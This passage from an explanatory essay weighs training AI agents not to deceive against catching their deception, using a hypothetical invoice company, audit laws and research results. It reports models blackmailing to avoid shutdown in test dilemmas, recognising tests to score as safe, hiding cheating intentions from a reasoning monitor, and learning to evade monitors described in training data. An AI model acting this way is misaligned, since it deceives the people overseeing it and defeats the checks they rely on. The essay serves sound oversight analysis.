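The main American commitment to outside audits is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026 pledged, in Anthropic's words, to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". By mid-October, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others.

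The pledge is voluntary, so a company that hires no auditor would break its promise but not the law. If each company hires an auditor of its choice, the arrangement will resemble the old system in Gujarat. The pledge also illustrates Cotra's complaint, because companies are bringing in evaluators before anyone has agreed on the standards they should apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

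SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that repeated a false report from its own AI system could be exempt if it had no reason to doubt the report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

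The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them but lets the developers run the evaluations themselves. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of these provisions, the power to appoint experts is the closest to the Gujarat reform, because those experts don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

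Government testers also have conflicts of interest. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It doesn't need their fees, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head is a political appointee. The current administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani note, so CAISI could come under pressure to avoid findings that support stricter rules. Such pressure would be easier to detect if CAISI published its methods and evidence, though it would face the same limits on confidential information that METR did.

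These rules cover the companies that develop the most capable models, not the invoice company that rents one, so its bank or customers would have to require an audit by contract. They could ask for an auditor the manager didn't choose, a fee that doesn't depend on the result, access to the original delivery notes, and a right to disclose anything the company removes from the report.

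## Dividing effort between preventing deception and catching it

The invoice company loses less money if its agent lies less often or if the company catches more of the lies. The first depends mainly on how the developer trained the model, and the second on the company's own checks. A simple formula puts the two on the same scale:

monthly loss = number of reports × rate of lying × (1 − catch rate) × loss per lie

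Suppose 0.2% of the 10,000 reports are false, a check examines every report before payment and catches 80% of the false ones, and each lie that gets through costs the full $5,000. The loss is 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $20,000 a month. Training that halves the rate of lying reduces the loss to $10,000. Improving the check to catch 90% of false reports has the same effect, because it halves the number missed.

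The two improvements differ more in value when checks are weak. If staff inspect one report in six and recognise 60% of the false ones, they catch 10% of lies, and the loss is $90,000. Doubling the inspections would save $10,000 and take another 139 hours, while halving the rate of lying would save $45,000.

### The case for prevention

Prevention means stopping a system from deceiving, mainly through training. It matters most where checks can't catch deception. If nobody can verify the agent's advice about replacing the main supplier, the catch rate is zero however much the company spends, and the company can reduce its losses only by making the agent lie less often. The same is true when the harm happens before anyone can review the agent's action, such as when it emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

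Training also costs little per use because the developer pays for it once and it improves every copy of the model, including copies at companies that check nothing. Having staff examine all 10,000 invoices would cost about $26,700 a month at $32 an hour, and the cost would grow with the number of invoices.

Another argument for prevention is that AI systems may become too capable for the people and programs that review them. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If reviewers can no longer recognise false reports, the system's honesty may be the only protection left.

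This last argument is weaker than it looks, because trainers also have to recognise bad behaviour before they can discourage it. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, notes that even optimists expect both monitoring and changes to training to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. The essay adds that nobody knows when this will happen, but that the methods will probably fail at about the same time.

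Developers have to hope that the honesty an AI system learns on work people can grade carries over to work people can't. How much carries over is an empirical question.

### How far training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper compares different kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model then committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

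| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model behaving well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also discussing its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. Its training data consists of conversations in which the user is tempted to break a rule or get around oversight, and the model only gives advice. These conversations look much less like the tests than the other training data does, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave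 and why, the rate was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later training by trial and error, which developers might have expected to reduce them.

None of these tests measured false reports of finished work. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty scoring program if its training rewarded that. An agent that reports a false match to get an invoice accepted is doing much the same thing. The results are therefore encouraging about blackmail, but they are little help in predicting whether the invoice company's 0.2% would fall.

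Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the tests can make the tests a worse guide to its behaviour. Such training lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way.

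*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another reason for Sonnet 4.5's good scores, which is that the model had become much better at recognising tests. It scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed that recognition. Because the tests were designed to tempt the model, the 8% rate doesn't predict how often it would misbehave in actual use. But a customer who had dropped its own checks because of the 0% score would have made a mistake.

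In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Lindsey was describing what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues showed, in experiments on older models, that training on well-chosen material can generalize widely. A customer cannot tell beforehand whether a model's training will generalize well.

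Even people who think well of today's models hesitate to rely on training for later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this more to their limited abilities than to their training.

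### What checks add and where they run out

A check can catch a false report whatever caused it, and can do so on the task the company cares about. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks should be the basis for deciding whether to use an AI system at all. It recommends granting permission for a particular use of a model, because ability varies sharply between tasks that look alike. In one experiment it cites, consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities.

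Konrad and colleagues compare this to licensing a surgeon. Nobody needs a theory of how the surgeon's brain works, but hospitals want proof of competence in a defined role, records of results and a way to withdraw the licence. For an AI system, they ask for six things:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone else can check
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
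- set conditions for withdrawing permission

If any required item is missing, the system shouldn't go into use, however good the others are. This argument is mainly against the demand that developers first explain a model's inner workings, but it applies equally to a developer's assurance that it has trained the model to be honest. That assurance is about the model in general, while a supplier waiting for payment needs to know how the model handles invoices.

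Checks are also the only way to find out whether prevention has worked. Suppose the developer announces that a new model lies in 0.02% of reports, a tenth of the old rate. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the company would need 15,000 inspections that find no lies to confirm this, more than the number of invoices it receives in a month.

The obvious drawbacks are the staff time required and the delayed payments. Konrad and colleagues also describe limits that more staff wouldn't remove. Formal checks are decisive only within the system of rules they cover. Trials and monitoring give only probable answers, and a model that recognises a test or flatters its reviewers can distort the results. Organisations also often skip the monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US regulator included a planned study of the device after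 its release.

Finally, a check may come too late. If the invoice company catches 16 of 20 lies after the money has gone, it still has to get the money back.

### What fraud control suggests

In its fraud framework, GAO tells federal managers to concentrate on preventive controls, because trying to recover money after it has been paid out is expensive and often fails. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), supports this. It covers 2,402 cases, each the largest insider fraud that an investigator had recently finished investigating. In 56% of them, the victim recovered nothing, and only 15% of victims recovered everything.

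If the invoice company did no better, it would get nothing back on about nine of the 16 lies it caught after payment. That would add $45,000 to the $20,000 it loses on the four it never catches. The company should therefore hold suspicious payments where it can.

This guidance is sometimes a poor argument for training, though, because GAO uses "prevention" more broadly. Its preventive controls include checking a claim against other records before paying it, which for an AI agent is a form of verification. GAO advises acting before money is paid out, and a program that matches invoices with delivery records does that as well as an honest agent would.

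The background check is the fraud control that comes closest to relying on good character. In ACFE's cases, 64% of victims had run one on the future fraudster before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing wrong. Many people with clean records therefore go on to commit fraud, and an AI agent with clean test results might do the same. Background checks may still be useful, since the survey leaves out dishonest applicants whom employers turned away.

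ACFE also compared victims that had a given control with victims that lacked it:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Monitoring and analysis of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
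| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Outside audit of the accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |

These are correlations, so they may not reflect the effects of the controls themselves. Victims with a code of conduct had losses half as large as those without one, the same difference as for surprise audits, yet few people would expect a document to do as much as an unannounced auditor. Well-run organisations probably have both. Size may matter too, because 52% of victims with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones.

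If surprise audits help, they may do so by ending frauds sooner rather than by making the thief take less each month. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $9,300 a month both with and without surprise audits, though this is a crude calculation. The survey can't show whether audits also deter people from committing fraud, because it includes only organisations where fraud occurred.

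Surprise audits would be harder to justify if employers could guarantee an honest workforce. They can't, and developers can't guarantee an honest model, so both need some protection that prevents deception and some that catches it. For AI systems, however, one kind of protection can damage the other.

### When training teaches concealment

The formula assumes that improving the rate of lying or the catch rate doesn't affect the other. Training can break this assumption because a developer can penalise only the lies that some check flags. The model can then earn a better score either by lying less or by lying in ways that the check doesn't flag, and training reinforces whichever of these the model happens to do.

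OpenAI showed in 2025 that using a monitor to train a model can make the monitor less effective. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote about its plans in its reasoning, which a second model read to flag the cheating. This worked well until OpenAI penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The first model then learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

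Suppose training halves the invoice agent's rate of lying to 0.1% but also teaches concealment, so that the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 20 | 10 |
| Lies the check flags | 16 | 4 |
| Lies that get through | 4 | 6 |
| Monthly loss | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Lying has fallen by half, but the company is losing 50% more. The manager sees flags fall from 16 to four and may conclude that lying has fallen by three-quarters. The training would have been worthwhile if the catch rate had stayed above 60%, the rate at which the loss would be $20,000, as before.

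A model can learn to conceal things even when no penalty targets its reasoning. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which training models on people's ratings of their answers could make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them, on both complex questions and programming tasks. The raters didn't mean to reward deception, but they couldn't tell good answers from persuasive ones, so the model got better at producing answers that looked good to them.

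Other training makes lies easier to catch. A project listed by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, taught models to disclose when they were exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models then went through training that rewarded such exploits, and the earlier training made the exploits much easier to detect. If a developer could raise the invoice company's catch rate from 80% to 90% this way, the loss would fall to $10,000, even if the agent lied as often as before.

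### Keeping some checks out of training

The usual remedy for concealment is to never reward or penalise the model for the results of some checks, even if the developer trains against others. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar by judging their training on tests that looked very different from the training material.

The invoice company could send its developer the false matches found by comparing invoices with scanned deliveries, but keep to itself the results of phone calls to a random sample of suppliers. Suppose that calling every supplier would expose half of all lies, both before and after the new training. The calls would have found ten of the 20 earlier lies and five of the ten later ones, a fall of half, whereas the flags from the first check suggested a fall of three-quarters. A gap like that is a sign of concealment, but with a realistic sample of calls, the company would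 need many months of results to see it.

Keeping a check separate from training means giving up useful training material. When the phone calls reveal a new kind of lie, the developer will want examples so that it can train the system not to tell it, and withholding them leaves other customers exposed to the same lie. As a compromise, the company could hand over the examples and then replace the check with a new one, but this is practical only if it can keep inventing checks.

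A check can also lose its independence without entering the training data. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags on a private test, it selects for models that pass the test, whether they are honest or good at hiding deception. This selection pressure is weaker than direct training, because 20 versions offer far fewer chances to find a way around the check than millions of training steps, but it accumulates if the developer does this for every release.

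Models may learn about checks from their training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of research, summarises a finding that training data describing monitors or the design of tests led models to evade the monitors and score as safer. This is a problem for researchers who publish their methods. Anthropic, for instance, has built a collection of transcripts that leading monitoring systems fail to catch. The collection should help developers repair those systems, but it would be harmful in a future model's training data. The invoice company can at least keep its sampling rules and seeded invoices out of any documents its agent reads.

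### Whether distrust damages cooperation

Some people object to designing for deception at all, because people who are treated as suspects may become less cooperative. In an experiment published in 2006 by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player decided how many points to give another, and each point given was worth two to the receiver. Beforehand, the receiver could demand a small minimum or leave the choice free. Most givers gave less when the receiver demanded a minimum, and many said they took the demand as a sign of distrust.

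The effect is real but may be smaller than it first seemed. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported repeating the experiment four times, with 476 participants. They again found that control had hidden costs, but these usually didn't outweigh its benefits. Both studies used brief games between strangers, so they don't show how years of inspections affect a warehouse team.

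At the invoice company, the clerks whose work contains seeded errors, the warehouse staff whose counts are repeated, and the suppliers who wait longer for their money are the most likely to resent the checks. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, givers reacted less badly to a required minimum when the rules of the game imposed it than when the other player chose to impose it. The company should therefore publish a rule that applies its checks to everybody, and avoid singling out one clerk without evidence.

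Resentment is less of a concern with AI agents than with human employees. Warnings of a review reduced cheating in some models, but neither Ghosh nor Ozer and Nti measured whether the agents became less helpful in other ways. An agent trained on human writing could conceivably imitate an offended employee, but there is currently better evidence that describing checks to a model teaches it to avoid them than that it makes the model act resentful.

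Distrust also needn't conflict with the kind of training that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues, which gave the model reasons to behave well. A developer can tell a model why people check its work while keeping the details of particular checks private.

### Where the next hour of work should go

The invoice company doesn't train its agent, so its options for prevention are limited. It can choose a model with a better record on similar work, state its rules plainly, and accept "could not verify" as an answer. These steps take little enough effort to do first.

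The company can then compare the cost of better checks with the money they save, which shrinks as prevention improves. With 20 false reports a month at $5,000 each, raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves $1,000, enough to pay for 31 hours of staff time. If a better model made only two false reports a month, the same improvement would save $100, enough for about three hours.

The company shouldn't use this reasoning to stop checking entirely, because it would then have no way of noticing if the lying came back. Suppose it keeps 500 random inspections a month, for about $1,300. If a new version of the model went back to producing 20 false reports a month, and staff recognised every one they examined, they would have a 64% chance of catching at least one in the first month and an 87% chance within two.

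A developer faces a different choice because it can both train the model and build monitors for it. Training is most valuable for work that customers can't check, such as open-ended advice, and for actions that nobody can undo. For invoices, which a program can check by comparing three documents in a fraction of a second, customers will gain more if the developer makes the agent cite the documents it used.
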